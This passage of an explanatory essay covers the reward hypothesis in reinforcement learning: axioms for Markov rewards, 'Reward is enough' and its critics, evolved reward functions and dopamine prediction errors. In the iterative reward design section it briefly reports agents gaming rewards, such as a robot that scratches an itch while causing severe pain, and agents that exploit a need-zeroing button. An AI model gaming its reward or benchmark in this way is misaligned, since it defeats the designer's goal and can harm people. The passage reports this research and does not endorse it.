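Memory doesn't help with another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. An owner might, for instance, want the robot to serve soup during power cuts, in a house where the power can't fail. Two robots that differ only in whether they would serve soup then have the same experiences, so they get the same rewards. This counts against the hypothesis only if a goal can include how an agent would act in situations that never arise.

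### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because chance affects which history occurs, the options $A$, $B$ and $C$ are lotteries that assign a probability to each history. $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means that they are equally good. The mixture $pA + (1-p)B$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good as the other's. This definition excludes the soup example, because the two robots produce the same histories.

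The first four conditions, or axioms, come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ | Any two options can be compared, though they may tie. |
| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ | Preferences don't run in circles. |
| Independence | For $0 < p < 1$, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$ | Mixing both options with the same third option doesn't change their order. |
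| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$ | Some gamble between the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one. |

Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks the options correctly. The reward at each step could then be the rise in $u$, as with the utility function in *Learning What to Value*. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $t$ be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let $t \cdot A$ be the option in which $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. The axiom is

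$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

where the discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, both sides are fair coin tosses between two futures, one of which starts with an extra step, such as a wait for a bus. The axiom requires indifference about which future gets the wait. In terms of utility, the general version is

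$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

So putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the gap between them but can't reverse it. If $A$ is worth 10, $B$ is worth 4 and $\gamma(t) = 0.9$, the gap falls from 6 to 5.4. Now let $B$ be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and call the utility of the single step its reward, $r(t)$. For any history $h$, the equation becomes

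$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

which is the rule that the return obeys. Bowling and colleagues' theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward function and discount rank the options in the same way.

The kitchen owner's preferences break the fifth axiom. The owner prefers pasta for dinner after a fish lunch and fish for dinner after a pasta lunch, so one of the lunches must reverse the owner's ranking of the two dinners.

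The theorem does not determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling all of them gives the same preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they refer to the same preferences.

Completeness may be the most demanding axiom for a general agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues discuss the view that some values, such as happiness and justice, can't be compared. Being unable to compare two options is different from valuing them equally. If two jobs are equally good, a small pay rise in one should make it better, but someone choosing between life as a nurse and life as a musician may still be undecided after such an offer. A reward function always produces a comparison, so a designer who doesn't know how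 two options compare still ends up specifying an answer.

Another objection is that psychologists have found many violations of the axioms in people's actual choices. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from their behaviour in pursuing it. This reply is good for someone who would correct a pair of inconsistent choices after noticing the inconsistency, but weaker for someone who thinks it over and stands by both.

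### The agent's preferences and the designer's

Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases by who has the preferences. In what they call subjective goals, the agent has the preferences and can work out the reward from its own observations. In objective goals, a designer has the preferences and watches the agent, perhaps seeing things the agent can't. The theorem also holds for objective goals, with histories made up of the designer's observations. In this version, the designer discounts the rewards before sending them, so the agent only has to add them up.

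In the kitchen, the owner can remember lunch even if the robot can't. If the owner's observation at dinner includes the lunch dish, the owner can give a point when dinner differs from lunch. This reward depends only on the owner's current observation, and it ranks all four menus correctly. But the robot may have trouble learning from it. While the robot is still trying different lunches, pasta at dinner earns a point on some days and nothing on others, and the robot can't tell why because it doesn't remember lunch. A reward function can therefore express the designer's goal perfectly and still be hard for a particular agent to learn from.

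### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

The owner of a delivery robot wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that it scratches the walls no more than once a week on average. The robot has three speeds, with these weekly averages:

| Speed | Deliveries | Scratches |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 0 |
| Medium | 12 | 1 |
| Fast | 20 | 2 |

This owner prefers medium speed, then slow, and finds fast unacceptable. Suppose the designer gives one point per delivery and subtracts $k$ points per scratch, so that slow scores $10$, medium scores $12 - k$, and fast scores $20 - 2k$. Medium beats slow only if $k < 2$ and beats fast only if $k > 8$, so no penalty makes medium score highest.

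The designer could instead reward the medium setting directly, which would rank the three speeds correctly. But the robot can also toss a coin each week to choose between slow and fast. This averages 15 deliveries and one scratch, so the owner should prefer it to medium. Its expected reward is halfway between the rewards for slow and fast, so it can't be higher than the reward for medium if medium has the highest reward of the three.

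The owner's rule breaks the independence axiom. The owner prefers medium to fast, but prefers a coin toss between fast and slow to one between medium and slow, which averages only 11 deliveries. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) attributes such reversals to limits on averages, because mixing a safe option with an unacceptable one can bring the average within the limit.

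Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if a single Markov reward ranks every policy as a combination of several reward functions does, then a weighted sum of those reward functions gives the same ranking. So, except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward cannot give safety strict priority over speed, or rank policies by their worst score on the original rewards. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about adding up different people's wellbeing.

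Designers can avoid this limit by using several numbers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a Markov reward with several components can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. In the kitchen, for example, one score could count fish and another pasta, with dinner's points multiplied by 0.9. If the owner requires both scores to reach 0.9 on the first day, only the two acceptable menus pass, and the robot needs no memory.

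Caution about risk is also hard to express. Skalse and Abate describe a choice between 5 points for certain and a 50% chance of 11. The gamble averages 5.5, so a standard agent takes it. Economists usually model caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root of the total. But taking the square root of each reward doesn't give the square root of the total. Without discounting, one reward of 16 points would count as 4, while four rewards of 4 points, which add up to the same total, would count as 8. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply any of the standard cautious utilities to the return across all possible courses of events.

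A reward can express this kind of caution if the state records the points so far. The reward can then be the rise in the square root of the total. If the agent gets 4 points four times, the first 4 points earn a reward of 2, the second 4 earn about 0.83, and all 16 together earn 4.

Memory doesn't make every goal expressible as a reward. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself, while its designer penalises variance in the total. If the penalty is large, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. They point out that memory overcomes the problem, and it does let a reward single out this policy. But a variance penalty also violates independence, so no reward can reproduce its full ranking of options. With a penalty of four times the variance, a certain 2 beats a certain 1,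 yet a coin toss between 1 and 0 beats a toss between 2 and 0.

That last preference looks like a mistake, but the Allais paradox, which Abel and colleagues cite, is harder to dismiss. In it, many people give up some expected money for certainty but refuse the same trade when both options are unlikely to pay out. Someone who stands by both choices has a goal that no reward function can represent, no matter how much the agent remembers.

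Skalse and Abate also consider modal goals, which concern what remains possible. For instance, an owner might want a robot always to be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. They prove that every modal goal has a matching ordinary reward function in any given environment, but no single reward function matches it in all environments unless the goal doesn't actually depend on what is possible. In one house, the designer could list the rooms whose doors lock behind the robot and penalise entering them, but the list would be wrong in the next house. Making the list also requires a detailed map, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in places the designer hasn't mapped.

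Machines can still pursue such goals. Researchers have written algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk and avoiding side effects, which use something other than the expected sum of a single reward.

In an earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate treat their results as a disproof. Bowling and colleagues instead give the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. Their mathematical results are compatible, and the dispute is largely about which preferences should count as goals. A limit on average scratches seems an ordinary thing to want. But an owner who learned that it permits alternating slow and fast weeks might decide to limit the scratches in each week instead, and a reward function with memory can penalise the second scratch in a week.

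### Whether almost any reward would do

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) put forward a separate hypothesis, about abilities rather than goals. They propose that intelligence and all its abilities serve one purpose, maximising the agent's reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other animals that might steal them. It would need many of the same abilities if it maximised survival time instead.

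Silver and colleagues' main evidence from machines is DeepMind's program AlphaZero. It received a reward only at the end of each game, and it learned openings, tactics and endgames in pursuit of that reward. Researchers had previously treated these as separate problems. Silver and colleagues conjecture that the same would happen in richer environments, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

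"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect many pebbles, the agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation. The paper concludes that whether intelligence emerges may depend little on which reward signal the agent receives.

Silver went further on DeepMind's podcast in 2022. His colleague Raia Hadsell had asked where a reward that could drive all that learning would come from. Silver answered that "maybe we can put almost any reward into the system" and still see amazing things if the environment is complex enough. He was content for future AI systems to have different goals, such as controlling satellites, sailing boats or playing chess.

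*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives, and that a weighted sum can miss the best compromise, as it misses the medium speed. It also argues that an agent with separate rewards adapts faster when priorities change. Suppose the penalty for a scratch rises from 1 point to 10 because the owner has put up expensive wallpaper. An agent that predicts deliveries and scratches separately can immediately work out that slow now beats fast by 10 points to 0, while an agent that has learned only totals has to learn new ones.

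Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from animals is less decisive against the reward hypothesis than constraints and strict priorities. They note that hunger, thirst and pain operate on different timescales, and that food is worth more to a hungry animal. But a single reward can vary with the animal's internal state, as the mouse's reward for cheese does. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* also argues that having many drives doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis.

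Vamplew and colleagues' other main objection is about safety. They find the pebble collector strikingly similar to the paper clip maximiser, and note that Silver and colleagues give no guidance on which reward would suit an AI system meant to serve people. They would rather keep the objectives separate, so that people can see the trade-offs and revise them. A report that fast delivery causes two scratches a week is more useful to an owner than a score of 18. Vamplew and colleagues don't expect people to choose the right objectives and trade-offs the first time.

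Much of this dispute comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that many different rewards could lead an agent to become intelligent. The pebble example supports this, though not for every reward, because an agent that earns 1 point per step whatever it does has no reason to learn anything. The second is that the choice of reward doesn't affect what the intelligent agent then does. Silver and colleagues don't argue for that, and the pebble example counts against it. If very different rewards produce similar abilities, we can tell little from an agent's abilities about what it will use them for.

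Suppose two agents work on the same beach. One earns a point for every pebble it collects, and the other for every pebble still there at sunset. Both benefit from learning to recognise pebbles, predict the tides and persuade people, but the first persuades visitors to help it collect every pebble, while the second persuades them to leave the pebbles alone.

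## Evolution as a designer of reward functions

Somebody has to decide whether the machine on the beach earns a point for taking a pebble or for leaving it there, but nobody decided what animals should find rewarding. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature defines no reward function for organisms, so their inborn preferences must have come from evolution. Evolution selects for fitness, which is success in leaving descendants, but animals also get reward from other things. A squirrel gets reward from eating nuts, and the young of many species spend hours playing, which produces no descendants. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) explains why rewarding fitness itself can be a poor way to produce fit animals.

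### The optimal reward problem

Their framework separates two kinds of score. A fitness function gives one number to a whole lifetime. The reward function guides the agent's learning within that lifetime, and the agent never sees its fitness. The optimal reward function is the one whose learners have the highest fitness on average, across the environments they might be born into. In the version that Singh and colleagues published in 2010, it is

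$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including its learning method and limitations, and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could have. $E$ is an environment drawn from the set $\mathcal{E}$ with probabilities $P$. The expression $\langle A(r_A), E \rangle$ stands for the agent living in $E$ and learning from the reward function $r_A$. The history of that life is $h$, and its fitness is $F(h)$. The two $\mathbb{E}$s are averages over environments and over the chance events within each life, and $\arg\max$ picks the reward function with the highest average fitness.

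Suppose half of all squirrels are born in oak woods and half in pine woods. A squirrel rewarded by the taste of acorns has 12 surviving offspring in the oak woods and none in the pine woods, an average of 6. A squirrel rewarded by the taste of any fatty seed has 8 in either. The second reward function is better on average, even though it produces fewer offspring in the oak woods.

Learning is a search that happens inside the larger search of evolution. During its life, a squirrel learns where the seeds are in its own wood, and its value function stores what it has learned. Over many generations, selection can shape the reward function to fit what is true in every wood, such as the fact that fatty seeds are nourishing.

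The set $R_A$ also contains a reward function that copies fitness. If fitness is the number of children, this function gives a reward of 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. The optimal reward function does at least as well on average, because the fitness-based function is one of the candidates. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can do better.

### Thirst, boxes and worms

In the first experiment, a simulated agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and the corners differ from life to life. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

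The agent uses Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action in each state, and occasionally picks an action at random. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1 for being only thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither. The agent is almost always hungry, so the difference between −0.05 and −0.01 matters most, and it acts as a penalty of 0.04 for thirst.

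Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because agents penalised too heavily kept drinking and didn't eat often enough. The search was crude, since it tried only a fixed list of numbers. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead evolved small programs that computed the reward, and found a better reward function using the same two facts about hunger and thirst.

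The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The table shows the winning rewards.

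| State | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only | Best fitness-based reward, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
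| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both of the best reward functions favour opening a box, whether or not the agent gains anything by it. In the condition with the late food, agents with the best reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looks like play. When the food arrived, they already knew how to get it, while agents with the fitness-based reward had to start learning then. Agents with the best reward also ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited by one box for it to close, which takes ten steps on average and is slower than walking to the other.

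The third experiment, which Singh and colleagues added in 2010, has the most striking numbers. A simulated bird lives among three dead-end corridors, and there is a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square. Instead of Q-learning, it builds a model of the world by counting what has followed each action, and it plans with that model. Its reward is

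$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second term is therefore a reward for novelty, worth nothing for an action the bird took one step ago and 0.9 times $\beta_c$ for one it took ten steps ago. The search adjusted the two weights. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps.

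| Reward | Weight on eating, $\beta_F$ | Weight on novelty, $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that gets reward only for eating worms eats about one in its life. Its model predicts that a worm will turn up where it found one before, so the bird gets stuck. With the best weights, repeating an action after ten steps earns about six times as much reward as eating a worm. Anyone who inspected this reward function would conclude that the bird's main goal is to explore and that eating is secondary, although the weights were chosen only by how many worms the bird ate.

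### Why a limited agent needs other goals

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) trace the advantage of such rewards to the agent's limitations. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was never more than eight steps away, so a bird that could plan eight steps did as well as possible with a reward for eating alone. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. For birds in between, a reward for novelty helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

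They then hid the worm again and compared the bird that had the best reward, the one for novelty, with an agent that remembered which corridors it had already checked and planned accordingly. The planning agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The bird, which kept no such record, ate 0.075, or about 65% as many, so the novelty reward made up for much of its lack of memory.

The researchers built these worlds and chose the obstacles to suit the rewards they wanted to test, so the results show what is possible rather than what is typical. Sorg and colleagues therefore also used a standard exercise, in which an agent swings a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The designer wanted the agent to finish quickly. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip improved learning in every version except the one that represented the arm's position most coarsely.

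Short lives are a limitation too. Singh and colleagues note that with enough time, an unchanging environment and a suitable learning method, a simple fitness-based reward would eventually produce the fittest behaviour. But fitness depends on the whole life, including the years spent learning. If a child's only reward were one point for each baby they had, and all their value estimates started at zero, every temporal-difference error would be zero for perhaps twenty years, and the child would learn nothing from hunger, burns or falls in that time.

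Lack of knowledge has the same effect. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood cause and effect would do best with the goal "maximize the expected number of your descendants". An agent without that understanding does better if it values intermediate steps such as eating and having sex.

A simpler reason may also be that animals cannot sense their own fitness. The framework assumes that the agent could have a fitness-based reward, but an animal has no sense organ for its number of descendants, let alone for the survival of its relatives' genes. Evolution could only attach reward to things that a body can detect, such as sweetness, warmth or an unfamiliar smell. A programmer can get around this limit because a simulator can look up the relevant numbers. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced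 Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes to give simulated agents a point for each related genotype still alive, multiplied by its genetic similarity to their own.

Experiments on real animals fit this account. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys repeatedly press a bar for a look out of a window. Singh and colleagues conclude that exploration is a primary reward, which evolution built in just as it did the reward for food. In their view, the two differ in degree, because food is more directly connected to fitness. Psychologists once suspected that such animals had learned to like exploring because it had led to food, but a learned reward fades unless the food keeps coming, and the appeal of exploring does not. Children also start exploring too soon after birth to have learned its benefits.

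### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

In all these experiments, a researcher defined fitness, scored every life and kept the winner. Nothing in nature does that. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, removed the central score. Their agents move around a flat world, gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and by staying alive. At every step each agent has some chance of dying, which rises with age and with low energy, and some chance of having a child, which rises with high energy. The child starts with an untrained policy but inherits its parent's reward function, with small random changes:

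$$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|$$

where $n$ is the number of food items eaten at that step and $|a|$ is the strength of the movement. The two weights can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, and they started close to zero.

After 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was almost always positive in all five runs, and mostly above 4. Random changes alone would also have moved the weights away from zero, but if each run were equally likely to end up with a positive or a negative weight, all five would be positive only once in 32 times. The weight on movement was slightly negative in three runs, as if the agents felt fatigue, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving helps newborn agents, which have to learn to forage before they have ever eaten, although it wastes energy later.

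The results depended on how hard it was to make a living:

- In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents lived about 19 times as long. The food weight was only slightly positive and the movement weight showed no clear tendency, because agents survived whatever their rewards were.
- When all the food appeared around the centre of the world, almost nothing evolved.
- When the food moved from corner to corner, the food weight evolved as before, and the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

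Kanagawa and Doya also added a second kind of food. When it was poor in energy, its evolved reward weight ranged from negative to positive. When it was poisonous and drained the agents' energy, its weight was positive in most runs. These agents were rewarded for eating poison, but they were rewarded more for eating normal food, and that was enough to keep them alive. An evolved reward may therefore serve no purpose, and it would be a mistake to assume that every animal taste has a hidden benefit.

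The researchers still influenced the outcome. They chose the birth and death rules and set the energy an agent uses just to stay alive low enough for the population to survive. When they doubled that amount, 90% of the populations died out within about a million steps.

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) asked what happens when a harmless reward becomes dangerous. The simulated creatures ate, mated and collected coins. The coins were useless, but Bailey gave the creatures a reward of 0.3 for each one, along with 1 for each offspring and a penalty for dying early. The supply of coins then rose steadily to more than ten times its starting level, and the creatures spent more and more time on coins and less on food and mating.

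In some runs, mothers could pass on adjusted rewards. A mother that had earned more from coins than expected for its age gave its offspring a slightly higher reward for coins, and one that had earned less gave a slightly lower one. In some runs, inherited bodily traits such as size and lifespan could also evolve. The table shows what share of the 10 to 12 populations in each case survived.

| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
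|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Bodies | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour and bodies | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour and rewards | 80% | 83% |
| Behaviour, rewards and bodies | 75% | 0% |

Learning alone only delayed the collapse, because the creatures were learning to maximise a reward that included coins. When the rewards could change, the coin reward fell to about 0.03. Avid coin collectors had fewer offspring, so fewer young inherited a raised reward for coins. In another test, coins gave energy and made reproduction more likely. The coin reward rose to the maximum of 1, and the reward for ordinary food dropped well below its starting value of 0.3.

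When the coins were poisonous, a population's survival depended on how fast it adapted. Of 12 populations, 9 gave up the habit in time when the poison was weak and the supply rose slowly, but all 12 died out when the poison was strong and the supply rose fast. Genetic evolution would probably have been even slower, because Bailey's mothers pass on the results of their own experience, which is more like a family tradition than selection among random mutations.

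### No intended goal

A human who designs a reward function has a goal in mind, whereas evolution did not design human rewards in order to produce descendants. The human can therefore look at a high score and decide that the agent missed the goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes several such cases. It tests methods in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, checks a benchmark score that stands in for the designer's goal, and revises the reward. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm hard enough to cause severe pain. Of 67 policies for making simulated humanoids walk or crawl, 9 got at least three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged the movements of all 9 to be unnatural.

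Genes that get copied more often become more common, and evolution has no other standard. Fitness is therefore not a stand-in for some further goal, and if a parasite loses its eyes and leaves more descendants, no intention has gone wrong.

Other tests of survival would produce other rewards. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) describe a system in which language models write reward functions for worlds with no defined task, such as a card table. An agent trains on each reward, and the reward survives if that agent scores higher on it than every other agent in the population and higher than random behaviour. A reward for a pointless habit could pass this test if an agent could learn the habit. The system produces a wide variety of behaviour without any outside goal to select among the rewards.

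The $\arg\max$ in the formula also exaggerates what evolution achieves, because it selects the best possible reward function. Singh and colleagues say their argument requires only that some reward functions have an advantage over others. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* goes further and suggests open-ended search for novelty as a complementary model of adaptation that doesn't rely on maximising a reward.

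Even if a reward evolved because it was useful, we may not be able to tell from it what it was useful for. Bailey imagines a population whose reward for eating rises to the maximum. The creatures that ate the most may have survived because their eating starved out another species that competed with them for space, though an observer would naturally conclude that they needed the energy.

### Sugar and contraception

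For most of human history, sweetness was a good sign that food contained energy, and people who liked ripe fruit were better nourished. Factories now produce sweet food cheaply and in any quantity, and the taste is as rewarding as ever. Artificial sweeteners provide that taste with practically no energy. The human reward function still responds to sweetness, even though sweetness no longer predicts energy and good nourishment as it used to.

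*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a similar failure in artificial agents. The agents had simulated needs, such as seeing new views and picking things up, and got reward when they satisfied them. A search over such rewards found one that also helped agents learn a task not used in the search. Metoyer then added a button that set every need to zero without penalty. On a task in which agents have to find a key and open a door, the average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the rate for agents without such needs. The search had never included such a button, so it could not select against rewards that agents could collect by pressing one.

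Singh and colleagues observe that sex, like childhood play, is only a predictor of evolutionary success, though a more direct one. Unlike someone who eats too many sweets, who may be mistaken about the consequences, people who use contraception understand how sex leads to children and use that knowledge to have sex without conceiving.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that an agent would need this understanding to do well with descendants as its goal. But people acquired it long after their rewards had evolved, and it didn't change what they found rewarding. The same could happen to an artificial agent. Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward for each planning depth, but if a designer gave a bird a strong reward for novelty because it planned badly, then improved its planning without changing the reward, the bird would use its better planning to seek novelty. The designer could then adjust the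 reward, and in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg and colleagues developed a method for doing this during the agent's life. Natural selection changes inborn rewards only from one generation to the next.

Contraception resembles reward hacking, except that it defeats no intended goal. Whether people have any reason to care about fitness is a separate question. Excess sugar and contraception also affect fitness differently. Much of the illness linked to excess sugar begins in middle age, when most people have already had their children, so it may reduce their fitness only slightly while doing them a lot of harm. Contraception can reduce a person's fitness to zero and leave them better off by their own account.

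Selection hasn't stopped. If some people inherit a stronger desire to have children, that desire may become more common now that contraception lets people have sex without having children. But the contraceptive pill has been on sale only since 1960, which is two or three generations. Kanagawa and Doya ran their simulation for 300 to 400 generations to evolve two numbers. At 25 years each, that many human generations would take 7,500 to 10,000 years.

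## How the human brain produces reward

An inherited taste for sweetness must depend on some mechanism in the nervous system. The most closely studied part of that mechanism involves dopamine, a chemical that certain cells in the midbrain release into many other brain regions. The recordings that made dopamine central to the study of reward suggest that it signals how far events differ from what the animal expected, although it is popularly known as the brain's pleasure chemical.

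### Dopamine and prediction error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped well below its normal rate at exactly the time the juice would have come. Nothing in the room marked that moment, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when to expect the juice.

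The temporal-difference error behaves the same way. In the mouse and cheese example, where $\gamma$ is 0.9, $V(\text{corner})$ ends up at 1 and $V(\text{sound})$ at 0.9. Nothing predicts the sound, so the mouse expects almost no reward just before it.

| Event | Error, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ | Dopamine neurons in the monkey's task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward arrives before any learning | $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$ | Burst |
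| Cue arrives after learning | $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0 = 0.81$ | Burst |
| Expected reward arrives | $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ | No change |
| Expected reward fails to arrive | $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ | Dip |

A later experiment tested whether dopamine also causes learning. A rat that already knows a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound later added to the light, because the food is no surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues got rats to learn about such a redundant cue by stimulating their dopamine neurons in place of the surprise.

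To compute an error in predicted reward, a brain needs a measure of the reward itself, and the recordings don't show where that measure comes from. Schultz and colleagues list access to this measure, $r(t)$, first among the things the computation requires, and in their simulation they set it to 1 when the reward arrives. The neurons they recorded responded to juice and to a morsel of apple but not to a puff of air on the hand, and the theory assumes this difference without explaining it.

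Recent work helps explain how the brain subtracts one prediction of reward from the next. In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, the neuroscientist Naoshige Uchida describes training mice by following an odour with direct stimulation of their dopamine fibres instead of water. Certain cells in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, came to respond to the odour. When Uchida's team stimulated those cells, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then fell quiet, which roughly subtracts the previous prediction from the current one. The same happened in untrained mice, so this part of the circuit seems to be inborn. But it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value, as Nathaniel Daw, who was not involved in the study, told Mesa.

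### The dispute over what dopamine signals

Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues have proposed a different explanation of the recordings. A temporal-difference learner predicts how much reward will follow a cue. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), the animal works backwards from a reward to identify which cues came before it more often than chance would explain, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

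Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, set up a test that could separate the two. They taught mice that an odour led to water 75% of the time. Some mice then also got extra water with no odour before it, while others got the same extra water after a second odour. In both groups, half the water now came after the first odour, so a simple backward count gives the same result for both. The mice whose extra water came without an odour licked less at the first odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. The mice whose extra water followed the second odour licked about as much as before, and their dopamine response to the first odour fell less.

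The forward-looking explanation is that unannounced water leads the mouse to expect more during the wait between trials, so the odour raises its expectations by less. If the mouse expects 0.75 of a drop at the odour and nothing during the wait, the odour raises its expectation by 0.75. If it has come to expect 0.3 during the wait, the rise is only 0.45. But the fit depends on how the modeller assumes mice represent the wait. A version in which they time the whole task perfectly predicts a fall in both groups.

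In January 2026, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defended the backward-looking model. Mice may treat two odours that lead to the same water as one kind of event. If so, that kind of event still comes before every drop for the mice with announced water, and this could protect what they learned about the first odour.

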